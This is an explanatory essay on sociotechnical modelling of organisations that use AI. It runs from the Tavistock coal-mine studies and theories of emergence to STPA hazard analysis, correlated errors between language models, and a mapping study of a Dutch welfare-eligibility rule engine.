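# Sociotechnical modelling of organisations that use AI: anticipating emergent behaviour and risk

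## What a sociotechnical system is and what "emergent" means

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisational arrangements and technology that produce results together and shape one another. Coal mines, hospitals and air traffic control centres are examples. Sociotechnical modelling describes the people, the technology and the links between them in a single structure, called a joint model, usually to find out how the system might go wrong. It suits organisations that use artificial intelligence because some of their risks come from how staff, rules and software fit together, and would remain even if every part worked as intended.

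### Origins in the coal mines

The idea dates from 1949, when the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for ways to raise British industrial output without heavy investment. Coal was a particular worry because productivity in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist, one of the Institute's researchers, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that the lead came from Ken Bamforth, a former miner then training at the Institute. Bamforth went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked and found the men on a new seam working in small, self-managing groups. They swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Accidents were infrequent and output was high.

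Most mechanised pits were organised quite differently. The machinery had brought in "longwall" mining, in which a large crew works a long coal face in a fixed cycle of tasks. Managers had broken up the older self-governing groups, given each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors. Engineers assumed that the machines required this, but the men at the new seam had machines too, which suggested that they didn't. Trist argued that technology limits how work can be organised but still leaves more than one option.

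A later Tavistock study in the Durham coalfield came close to a controlled test. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall units that worked the same seam at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On the conventional unit, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, called composite, 41 men formed one team, shared their pay equally and rotated through the tasks. Absence accounted for 20 per cent of possible shifts on the conventional unit and 8.2 per cent on the composite. By the end of the coal-loading shift, 69 per cent of cycles were behind schedule on the conventional unit, compared with 5 per cent on the composite. Output reached 78 per cent of the estimated potential on the conventional unit and 95 per cent on the composite.

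Men in the conventional unit spent 32 per cent of their time at the face on work outside the main cycle, and 25 of those 32 points went on work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton, so they set the roof supports with little thought for the pullers, who had to move the conveyor afterwards. Management paid for the extra work, so nobody had much reason to object to it. Each group did what made sense for its own job, but the cycle as a whole kept falling behind.

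Trist and colleagues compared only one pair of coal faces, and they claim to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. They had to adjust the figures because the conventional pit had a worse haulage system. Pay and grouping also changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, but machinery alone plainly does not explain the gap.

Trist had first spoken of finding the best match between the technical and social sides of work. His colleague Fred Emery recast this as "joint optimisation", arguing that optimising either side alone makes the whole perform worse. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham findings but did very little with them. Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations*, tracing recurring problems with AI to a mismatch between the technology's design and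 the social system it enters. They argue from published literature and have not yet tested their framework in the field.

### The parts of an AI-enabled organisation

In an AI-enabled organisation, people and AI systems share the work. A hospital ward, for example, might use a tool that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. The tool is built around a model, a program trained on the records of past patients. A data feed supplies the model with pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a screen displays the score. A nurse reads the screen and decides whether to call a doctor, who decides on treatment. A protocol sets the score above which the nurse must call. A manager chose the tool and sets the ward's staffing, and a regulator determines whether the hospital may use such a tool and what it must report.

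Only the model, the feed and the screen are technology in the ordinary sense, but the organisation includes the rest as well. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) likewise treats an AI system that assists human operators as part of one sociotechnical system with those operators and the organisation's processes. Trist described hospitals as inherently sociotechnical long before they had such tools.

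The parts also change one another. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient takes measurements more often, so the data reflects her unease. If the protocol sets the threshold low, the screen produces many false alarms, and nurses start to answer them more slowly. The manager notices the delays and raises the threshold, which reduces the number of alarms and may restore some of the nurses' attention. This is a feedback loop, a chain of influences that returns to where it began.

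Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a controller that acts on something and receives information about the effect. If some of that information is missing, the damage can appear in surprising places. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, describes a flight simulator in Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although they were the same pedals as in the real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots waiting for the dip pressed the brakes longer and harder. The remedy was to change the software, because stronger pedals or better-trained pilots would have treated only the symptom.

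### Emergence, modest and strong

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because the rental cars on board would not drive off. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a ferry. In this example, which comes from Leveson and Thomas, no component of the car had failed. The stoppage was an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and cannot be seen in any part alone. Leveson and Thomas are most concerned with safety, which is also an emergent property.

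Social arrangements can produce the same kind of surprise. Trist reports on an American mine that tried a self-managing section in the 1970s and got good results for productivity and safety. The mine then opened a second such section at the same top rate of pay. Some experienced men withdrew their bids at the last moment, and a few new recruits won the places. Nobody had broken a seniority rule, but the resulting resentment split the union, and the attempt to extend the scheme to the whole mine failed. Neither the joint committee of managers and union members nor the researchers had foreseen this.

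The usual example for AI begins with automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Flehmig and colleagues describe how this may grow into a culture of automation complacency, which can arise when untrained and inattentive operators use a highly reliable AI system. They offer this as an illustration, not a finding, but it is easy to see how it would happen on the ward. A nurse who has checked two hundred scores and found them all sound learns that checking takes time. A manager who sees no errors stops allowing time for it, and new staff copy colleagues who no longer check. The tool's accuracy is therefore one cause of the complacency, though it looks like a pure gain when one examines the tool by itself.

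Philosophers use "emergence" for two different claims. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. He calls it strongly emergent when nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts even in principle, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear case. His example of weak emergence is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In the best-known version, the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on whether it is on now and how many of its eight neighbours are. The rule concerns single cells, yet a five-cell pattern called the glider travels diagonally across the grid unless something gets in its way. Few people would guess this from the rule, but anyone can work it out by applying the rule step by step.

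*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) offers a stricter definition. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the external conditions and the rule that governs how the system's parts change, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step. Emergence in Chalmers's sense depends partly on the observer, since what surprises a novice may not surprise an expert. Bedau's definition avoids this dependence because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

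Studying organisations requires only weak emergence, mostly in Chalmers's looser version. Nobody has written down the complete rule by which a hospital ward changes from one hour to the next, so nobody can show that simulation is the only way to predict the ward's behaviour. The ferry stoppage was easy to explain afterwards, and anyone who had happened to think about rental cars and ferries together could have predicted it. Strong emergence would defeat the purpose of modelling, because a model of the parts and their interactions could not anticipate behaviour that did not follow from them.

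Some definitions in the AI literature come close to the strong claim, probably by accident. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that cannot be deduced or explained from the single components but arises through their interaction. The first half sounds like strong emergence, but the second half contradicts that reading because the interaction explains the behaviour. The opposite mistake is to call any property emergent if the whole has it and the parts do not. Chalmers points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards would then count as having emergent properties.

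In research on large language models, "emergent abilities" means something different. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote the standard definition from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, which is abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody can predict by extrapolating from the small ones. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was right 8 per cent of the time and one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. Some of these jumps become smooth curves when success is measured more finely, and researchers still disagree about how many. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, finds no consensus even on the definition. That dispute is about what a single model can do as it grows, whereas complacency on the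 ward depends on what the model, the nurses and the manager do together, and could arise even with a small, simple model.

### Losses and hazards

Before analysts can search systematically for what might go wrong, they have to say what that would be. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include death, injury, a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In their example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers do not control. The analysis therefore concentrates on the release, which they can control.

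On the ward, the loss might be the death of a patient whom timely treatment would have saved. The hazard would be that a deteriorating patient goes without a clinician's attention. In this vocabulary, a wrong score from the model or an alert ignored by the nurse is a possible cause of the hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from a list of component faults tend to overlook the less obvious causes. For instance, a patient could go unattended even if the score was correct and the nurse was conscientious, because the protocol sent every call to a doctor who was in surgery.

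### What a joint model is for

The word "model" now has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The AI model scores patients, while the joint model describes the ward, including the AI model. People build joint models to find risks, estimate them, or watch for them once the system is running.

After identifying which combinations of events could cause a hazard, analysts have to estimate how likely and how serious those combinations are. These estimates tend to leave out social factors. Flehmig and colleagues start from Kaplan and Garrick's classic formula, R = {⟨s, f, c⟩}, which defines risk as a list of accident scenarios s, each with its likelihood f and consequences c. In the standards and textbooks they reviewed, they found no risk formula with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose adding a term called "sociotechnical alignment", a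 number above 0 and no higher than 2. Values below 1 lower the risk and values above 1 raise it. The number would depend on the transparency of the AI system, the competence and trust of its operators, and the organisation's safety culture. But they don't specify the function that would combine these factors, so the term's value can't yet be calculated. They demonstrate the idea with a qualitative case, the fuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen.

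To watch for risks, analysts need signs that appear before a loss occurs. Leveson and Thomas call these leading indicators, and analysts can derive them from the scenarios they have already found. If one scenario involves complacency, the hospital might track how often nurses examine a patient before accepting a low score.

Some joint models are diagrams. A control structure, for example, shows who or what directs whom and what information comes back, and experts ask what could go wrong at each link. Others are simulations, in which a programmer writes rules for the parts and a computer runs them forward in time. An expert with a diagram can consider things nobody has measured, such as a doctor's reluctance to be woken at night. The diagram of the ward would show that false alarms, slow responses and the alarm threshold form a loop, but it would take a simulation to show whether the loop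 settles down within a week or swings back and forth for a year.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Leveson and Thomas hold that basic systems theory is enough for engineering, including the design of organisations, and that engineers don't need complexity theory, the later study of adaptive and non-linear behaviour. Bedau's definition implies a limit to that view, because experts cannot derive a behaviour that is weakly emergent in his sense by reasoning over a diagram. Bedau admits that simulation has a weakness too, since a derivation by simulation can be so full of accidental detail that nobody can survey it or understand how it works.

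## Why technical and social models are both thought necessary

A joint model takes more work than a test of the software or a survey of the staff, so anyone who proposes one has to show that the simpler studies miss something. Most of the argument for joint models comes from safety engineering, whose researchers have studied accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and power stations for decades. They argue that tests of the technology miss accidents in which nothing broke, dangers that depend on the setting, and changes in how people behave once they have the technology. There is also an argument that someone who studies only the organisation will miss facts about the software.

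### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside, but it did react and gave off gas. Meanwhile the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high. An automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst. The protective devices all worked as designed, as Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, but the design itself was at fault.

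Older methods of hazard analysis don't prompt an analyst to consider such an event, because they analyse failures. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a list of components and sets out how each can fail and what would follow. For the device that closed the route to the flare, the failures listed would include sticking open and closing without a command. An analyst could add closing on command at a bad moment, but it would probably be left out because it isn't a failure.

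Software makes this harder. It doesn't wear out or break at random, as Leveson notes, and usually contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended in circumstances they had not thought through. Fault trees also make it easy for analysts to multiply small probabilities. Suppose an accident requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a cut in maintenance disables all three one time in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher than that.

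At Moerdijk, the protective devices worked as designed, but the organisation did not. The composition of the catalyst had changed since the original tests, and nobody repeated them. Shell did not follow its own procedures for managing change, and it gave the restart to operators who lacked the qualifications that its safety report required. One could call these failures too, though a list of components would not contain failures of this kind.

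*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on investigations of disasters in several industries, from Chernobyl to the Boeing 737 MAX, and finds similar conditions behind them. Organisations underestimated risks, rewarded speed, worked in a permanent rush and discouraged bad news. They inferred a system was safe because its parts were, and after a disaster they blamed the operators. Kroll and colleagues see the same habits among AI developers, who treat good benchmark results as evidence of safety and leave the remaining problems to a "human in the loop".

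The comparison includes only cases that ended badly, so it cannot show how many organisations with the same habits came to no harm, and it is little help in estimating how likely an accident is. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that sound parts guarantee a safe whole.

### What a test score describes

The AUC in that title, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as patients who will deteriorate and patients who won't. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of the first group higher than a randomly chosen member of the second. A hospital could calculate it without knowing whether anyone reads the scores or whether a doctor is free to respond to them. Two wards could therefore use the same model, with the same AUC, and have very different numbers of avoidable deaths.

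A model with a better score can do more harm. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a more accurate image classifier that makes automated surveillance more effective. They also cite a model for allocating care that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had received less care for the same conditions. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that choosing spending as the target had introduced it.

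The view that both models are needed predates the current AI industry. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces the field of system safety to the observation that engineers cannot make a system safe merely by analysing its technical components in isolation. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to AI, arguing that design choices about the model cannot ensure safety alone, because it also depends on the context of use and the institutions around it. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that safety audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon.

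Testers could make their tests more realistic, for example by trying the model on a simulated ward with real nurses. This is a good suggestion, but a defender of testing who makes it gives up their original position, because a test that includes nurses and a protocol is no longer a test of the model alone. Such a test also covers only the situations its designers thought of.

### How people adapt

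Even a realistic test before deployment is done with people who are new to the tool. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes what happens after deployment as a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs shape decisions that then change the data, the incentives and the working conditions. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued more generally that under strong pressure behaviour will very likely migrate towards the boundary of acceptable performance (quoted in Chatzimichailidou, 2024). The growing complacency on the hospital ward would fit this pattern.

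Adaptation can also keep people safe. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) cites field studies of hospitals, emergency services and military operations in which team members changed their tools and routines as events unfolded, and stepped into one another's roles when someone needed help. It notes that most models of how people work with automation include only one person and one machine, so they cannot represent this behaviour. A model in which people adapt only by growing careless would be wrong too.

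Adaptation can undo a good test result. Suppose a software team makes 100 code changes a week. Five are faulty and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, so one gets through. The team then adopts an AI tool that triples the number of changes but keeps the fault rate the same, so 15 of the 300 weekly changes are faulty. The team has no additional reviewers, and the overloaded reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the faults, so nine get through.

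The number of faults that reviewers miss is V × e × (1 − c), where V is the number of changes, e is the error rate and c is the share of faults that reviewers catch.

| | Before the AI tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week (V) | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of faults caught (c) | 80% | 40% |
| Faults caught | 4 | 6 |
| Faults that get through | 1 | 9 |

V has tripled, and the share of faults that reviewers miss has also tripled, from 20 to 60 per cent, so nine times as many faults get through.

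A test of the AI would show that e was no worse than before. A survey of the staff before the change would show capable reviewers with enough time. A later survey might show that they feel rushed, but not which faults they had missed. They would be catching six faults a week instead of four, so they and their manager might conclude that review was going well. To predict the nine missed faults, we would need to know how much the tool will raise V and how c falls as V rises. The rise in V depends on the technology and how managers use it, while the fall in c depends on the reviewers.

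The fall to 40 per cent is an assumption. If the reviewers still caught 80 per cent, three faults would get through. The formula also helps to compare remedies. To get back to one fault a week by improving the AI alone, its developers would have to cut the error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Limiting the number of changes or hiring more reviewers might be easier.

### What a study of the organisation alone would miss

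Suppose the same invented team adds a second AI to check the code that the reviewers pass. In tests, this checker catches 80 per cent of faults, so about two of the nine faults that reach it should remain. But if it tends to overlook the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, and catches only three of the nine, six will remain. Interviews with the staff would not reveal whether the two AIs tend to overlook the same faults.

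There is evidence that AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and, more worryingly, between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

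*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how excessive such agreement looks depends on the baseline and on which models and questions one compares. Comparing with random choice, for instance, makes agreement look more excessive, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even two unrelated students. This matters for explaining why models agree, but less for the software team, which needs to know how often the checker misses the author's mistakes, whatever the reason.

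Staff may also not notice that a model has been updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied cases in which a new version of a model fails on a question that the old one got right. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old version answered "blue whale" and its successor answered "howler monkey". In their main comparisons on one coding benchmark, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed on between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. No warning sign they tested, such as low confidence, was the best predictor of these failures across all tasks and updates. They tested fairly small open models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

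An organisation may not even know that the model it uses has been updated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to check that the model they were using was the one the company had evaluated. One of the nine, DeepSeek, replaced the model behind a product several times without changing the product's name. Reviewers who had learned where the old version tended to go wrong would then be looking for errors in the wrong places. A staff survey would still count their experience as a strength, even though it had become misleading.

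### Safeguards that interact

If interactions cause accidents, adding a safeguard is not always an improvement, because it interacts with the rest of the system. In one hydrogen-fuelling example, an AI system warns control-room operators when leaking hydrogen is likely to reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that they can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the standard risk formula, the additions look like a clear gain because the AI should miss fewer leaks. But operators now have to weigh the AI, the monitor and their own judgement against one another. If nobody has explained the monitor or told them what to do when its output conflicts with the AI's, the additions could make things worse.

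Newer risk formulas also lack a term for the sociotechnical alignment that Flehmig and colleagues want to add. One, from Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, multiplies the probability of each hazardous event by its severity and by people's exposure and vulnerability to it. The last two factors bring in the human context but not alignment.

They concede that the standard formula can include such factors implicitly, which weakens their case for a separate variable. Confused operators make an accident more likely, and the formula already includes likelihood. An analyst who had accounted for the confusion there would count it twice by also multiplying by the new variable. The remaining argument for the variable is practical, since people tend to forget factors that aren't explicit in a formula. They also acknowledge that the hydrogen case does not formally validate the variable.

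Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, look for weaknesses that are built into a system and do not depend on an outside shock. They start from Charles Perrow's Normal Accident Theory, which holds that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in unfamiliar ways and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one step follows another with little time to intervene. To this they add research on organisations with unusually good safety records, and Leveson's work on control. From these they derive five things to examine:

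- how complex the interactions are
- how tightly the steps are coupled
- whether control is central or local
- how fast conditions and the system itself change
- how well the controllers can adapt

They apply the list to microgrids, small electricity networks that can disconnect from the main grid. Researchers have proposed AI for forecasting demand, detecting faults and managing the flow of energy. A good forecast loosens the coupling because it gives controllers time to prepare, but other functions then depend on the forecast. An AI fault detector can recognise more kinds of fault than a conventional one, but it can also be slower, which is dangerous in a small network with little capacity to absorb disturbances. Engineers also have to retrain it whenever somebody adds a source such as solar panels.

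Gazos and colleagues found that proposals for AI in microgrid energy management covered that function alone, not what happens when the forecaster and fault detector it depends on also use AI. If one of these systems deteriorates, the problem could spread to the others. Dangerous states could also build up through unforeseen feedback even if every module kept working reliably. These risks are inferred from the literature rather than observed, since AI in microgrids was still mostly at the research stage.

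Among other precautions, they recommend keeping a conventional controller ready to take over. This adds another part to the system, and safety researchers have long disagreed about whether added controls reduce risk or only add complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who holds that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still. Both sides can cite the Moerdijk accident, in which a device meant to protect the flare trapped the gas in the reactor.

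### The case for testing components

None of this makes component tests dispensable, and Kroll and colleagues call them necessary. They are also much easier to repeat. Once a team has assembled a fixed set of requests, it can run them on every new version of a model at little cost, and another team can run the same set and compare results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this purpose:

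D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests for which the new version produces a different kind of outcome. A high value may reflect an improvement, so the team can use D only to decide where to look. D also doesn't count changes from a right answer to a wrong one, which require separate scoring.

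Such tests catch real problems. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions of Anthropic's Claude broke formatting rules that other versions had followed, for example by adding explanations when asked for code only. An average correctness score would have hidden this. One database function passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. An unannounced update might be the cause, but one failure is weak evidence because language models can vary from run to run.

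Joint models depend on these results. In the invented example, the error rate multiplies everything else, so a team that guessed it wrongly would get the wrong answer however well it understood its reviewers. An organisation that can afford only one study of a new and poorly understood AI tool might reasonably start by testing the tool.

### Emergence, boundaries and power

Critics can fairly complain that "emergence" explains too much. Someone can say that any accident emerged from interactions among the parts, and it is hard to think of one that would prove them wrong. A long period without accidents does not settle the matter either because, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show that the hazards are absent.

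The best reply is to name a specific interaction before it causes harm. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. One expert team had used HAZOP, an established method in which engineers ask what would happen if flows, pressures or temperatures departed from their intended values. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply valve when one unit shut down, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, used Leveson's method, STPA, which examines the commands and feedback between controllers. This team identified the problem with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson has an obvious interest in the result. She also says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that most published ones have weaknesses.

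Every model also needs a boundary, and where it is drawn determines which hazards an analyst can find. Chatzimichailidou asks whether the system in question is the state, the organisation, the user or the language model. Gazos and colleagues left out the wider organisation around the microgrid, so their analysis could not reveal, for example, a budget cut that delayed retraining. Kroll and colleagues accept that an analysis is valid only within its own frame. They add that the more detailed an analysis is, the greater the risk that people will treat passing it as proof of safety.

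One way to choose the boundary is to start with the losses and include whatever could cause or prevent them. This still takes judgement, because almost anything could contribute to a loss. Basir's answer is that the model need not be exhaustive or fully predictive, as long as it identifies the important feedback paths and the points where small changes have large effects. That standard is reasonable for a model used to decide where to look, but a model that meets only this standard cannot be used to certify that an organisation is safe.

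The oldest complaint about sociotechnical theory, which Jiříčková (2025) reports in *Towards Fourth-Order Cybernetics in AI Governance*, is that it is too idealistic and neglects market forces and power relations. She replies that technology and organisation are inseparable, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. The critics could cite the National Coal Board's lack of interest in the Durham findings.

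Kroll and colleagues give a stronger reply by treating incentives as hazards in their own right. If a company rewards staff for releasing products and gives its safety reviewers no veto, that belongs in the analysis as much as a faulty sensor does. They point to site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will accept, and engineers can delay new launches once it is used up. Managers can usually override this, but the process is designed to make that difficult.

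The arrangement works partly because downtime costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues concede that when safety conflicts with a firm's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation. The regulator at Moerdijk lacked resources, which is partly why its annual inspections mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper. A joint model can show that this oversight was weak, but explaining why the government left it weak also requires political and economic analysis.

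## Models of who controls what

A control structure is a diagram of what each part of a system directs and what information it gets back. It can include parts as different as a regulator, a ward manager, a nurse and an AI model. The idea comes from Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, applies the same idea to accidents that have not happened yet.

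### Accidents as failures of control

In 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had a scrubber, a flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms, and none of them worked. Leveson explains in her chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) that these defences shared a cause of failure, because the plant had been saving money by cutting maintenance, switching off the refrigeration and hiring less qualified staff. She contrasts this with the Swiss cheese model that safety specialists often use, in which an accident is the rare moment when holes in separate defences line up.

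In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, which are conditions that the system must always meet, such as a minimum distance between aircraft in flight. An accident happens when the system fails to enforce a constraint. Leveson uses "control" for anything that enforces one, such as the design of a valve, a maintenance routine, a law or an insurance policy. She thinks the most effective control is to make it in people's own interest to behave safely.

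Controllers form a hierarchy. In a typical regulated industry, it runs from legislators down through regulators, company managers and operators to the physical process. Policies and orders go down, while measurements and reports go up. There are usually two such hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for operating it, and they have to communicate. An aircraft manufacturer must tell airlines what standard of maintenance its safety analysis assumed, and needs to hear from them how the aircraft performs. When several companies share the work, duties can fall between them. Leveson says this happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, where nobody had clearly divided the responsibilities.

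Each controller also needs a model of what it is controlling. Leveson calls this a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person. If the model is wrong, a sensible decision can be disastrous. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that vibrated as it unfolded its landing legs. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. A nurse who wrongly thinks that the risk score already accounts for a patient's new medicine has the same kind of faulty model.

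### The four steps of STPA

Analysts begin by naming the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They also define the system's boundary. On the hospital ward, the hazard was that a deteriorating patient would go without a clinician's attention. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that a clinician must attend to every deteriorating patient in time.

They then draw the control structure, usually starting with a few large boxes and adding detail later. The regulator decides whether the hospital may use the tool and receives reports of incidents. The manager sets the staffing and sees how quickly nurses respond to alarms. The nurse calls the doctor and checks whether the treatment has helped the patient. People, departments and software all appear as the same kind of box, so a missing report between two departments is as easy to see as a missing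 sensor.

In the third step, analysts take each control action in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The nurse does not call a doctor to a deteriorating patient |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The nurse calls the only doctor away from a sicker patient |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse calls after the patient has collapsed |
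| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The nurse ends close observation while the patient is still unstable |

The last row applies only to actions that continue for some time, so its example is observation rather than a phone call. Each entry has to state the circumstances as well as the controller, the action and the hazard, because none of the actions is unsafe in itself. Calling a doctor, for example, is normally the right thing to do.

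The fourth step is to trace the causes. A conscientious nurse might call too late because the data feed had stopped and the screen still showed the morning's score, or because she assumed a colleague had already called. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that new users can get stuck at this step and proposes a fixed format for writing such scenarios so that analysts can see which ones are missing. Each cause suggests a requirement, such as a warning when a score is out of date. Every entry refers back to an earlier one, so a manager who wonders why the warning is there can follow the reasoning back to the loss.

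### A benefits tool in a Dutch city

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study of Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, so people have translated the law into explicit rules and the program applies them to each applicant's data. Unlike the ward's model, it does not learn from past cases, so the study is of limited use for understanding what is particular to machine learning. But both tools raise much the same questions about who checks them and who hears about their mistakes.

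The city's public algorithm register describes 18 systems in use and classes Avola as high risk. The researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system someone could reconstruct from the register, and what people in different positions would add.

Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three on the governance of algorithms and one as the "product owner" who commissions and manages Avola's development. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations concerned with digital rights and open government. None were caseworkers, benefit applicants or software developers.

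The researchers first interviewed the city's staff and drafted a map, based mainly on the register entry. The ombudsman and civil society staff discussed the register in a separate workshop. The researchers then held two three-hour mapping workshops, one for the city's staff and one for the outsiders. Six of the eight people attended. After a short introduction to STPA, each participant received a large printout of the draft map and a worksheet with 11 questions, such as what was missing and where they would place themselves. They worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes for another 40. The researchers merged the six annotated maps into one and carried out the full STPA themselves, so the participants shaped the control structure but did not choose the losses or hazards.

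The final map runs from the applicant and the caseworker up to the Dutch Senate. City staff identified most of the political levels. They explained that the aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and that the aldermen rely on risk assessments when they approve or reject a system. The aldermen report to the city council, and the interior ministry and the two houses of parliament are above the council.

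The register mentioned the city's own complaints procedure, and civil society staff added other ways to complain, through the data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and the EU's AI Act. They also wanted to know who had taken part in the risk assessments, whether these covered the current version of Avola, and to whom the contractor that built it was accountable.

Ombudsman staff added the least to the map. Their additions were mainly counsellors and organisations that support young people. They doubted that such a map suited their work, which starts from what has happened to a particular person. One of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

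From this map and the city's internal documents, the researchers derived losses, hazards and unsafe control actions, including these:

| Loss | Hazard | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits | The logic behind a decision is opaque | The caseworker approves a wrong recommendation |
| Deterioration of the tool's performance | Errors go unidentified | Nobody requests a change, so the developer does not correct the rules |
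| No way to contest a decision | Too little information is available | The ombudsman cannot respond properly to a citizen's complaint |

The classification is a little loose. A deterioration in performance harms nobody until it produces a wrong decision, so by Leveson and Thomas's definitions it looks more like a hazard than a loss. Being unable to respond is also an odd control action, though it shows that a controller lacks the information to do the job.

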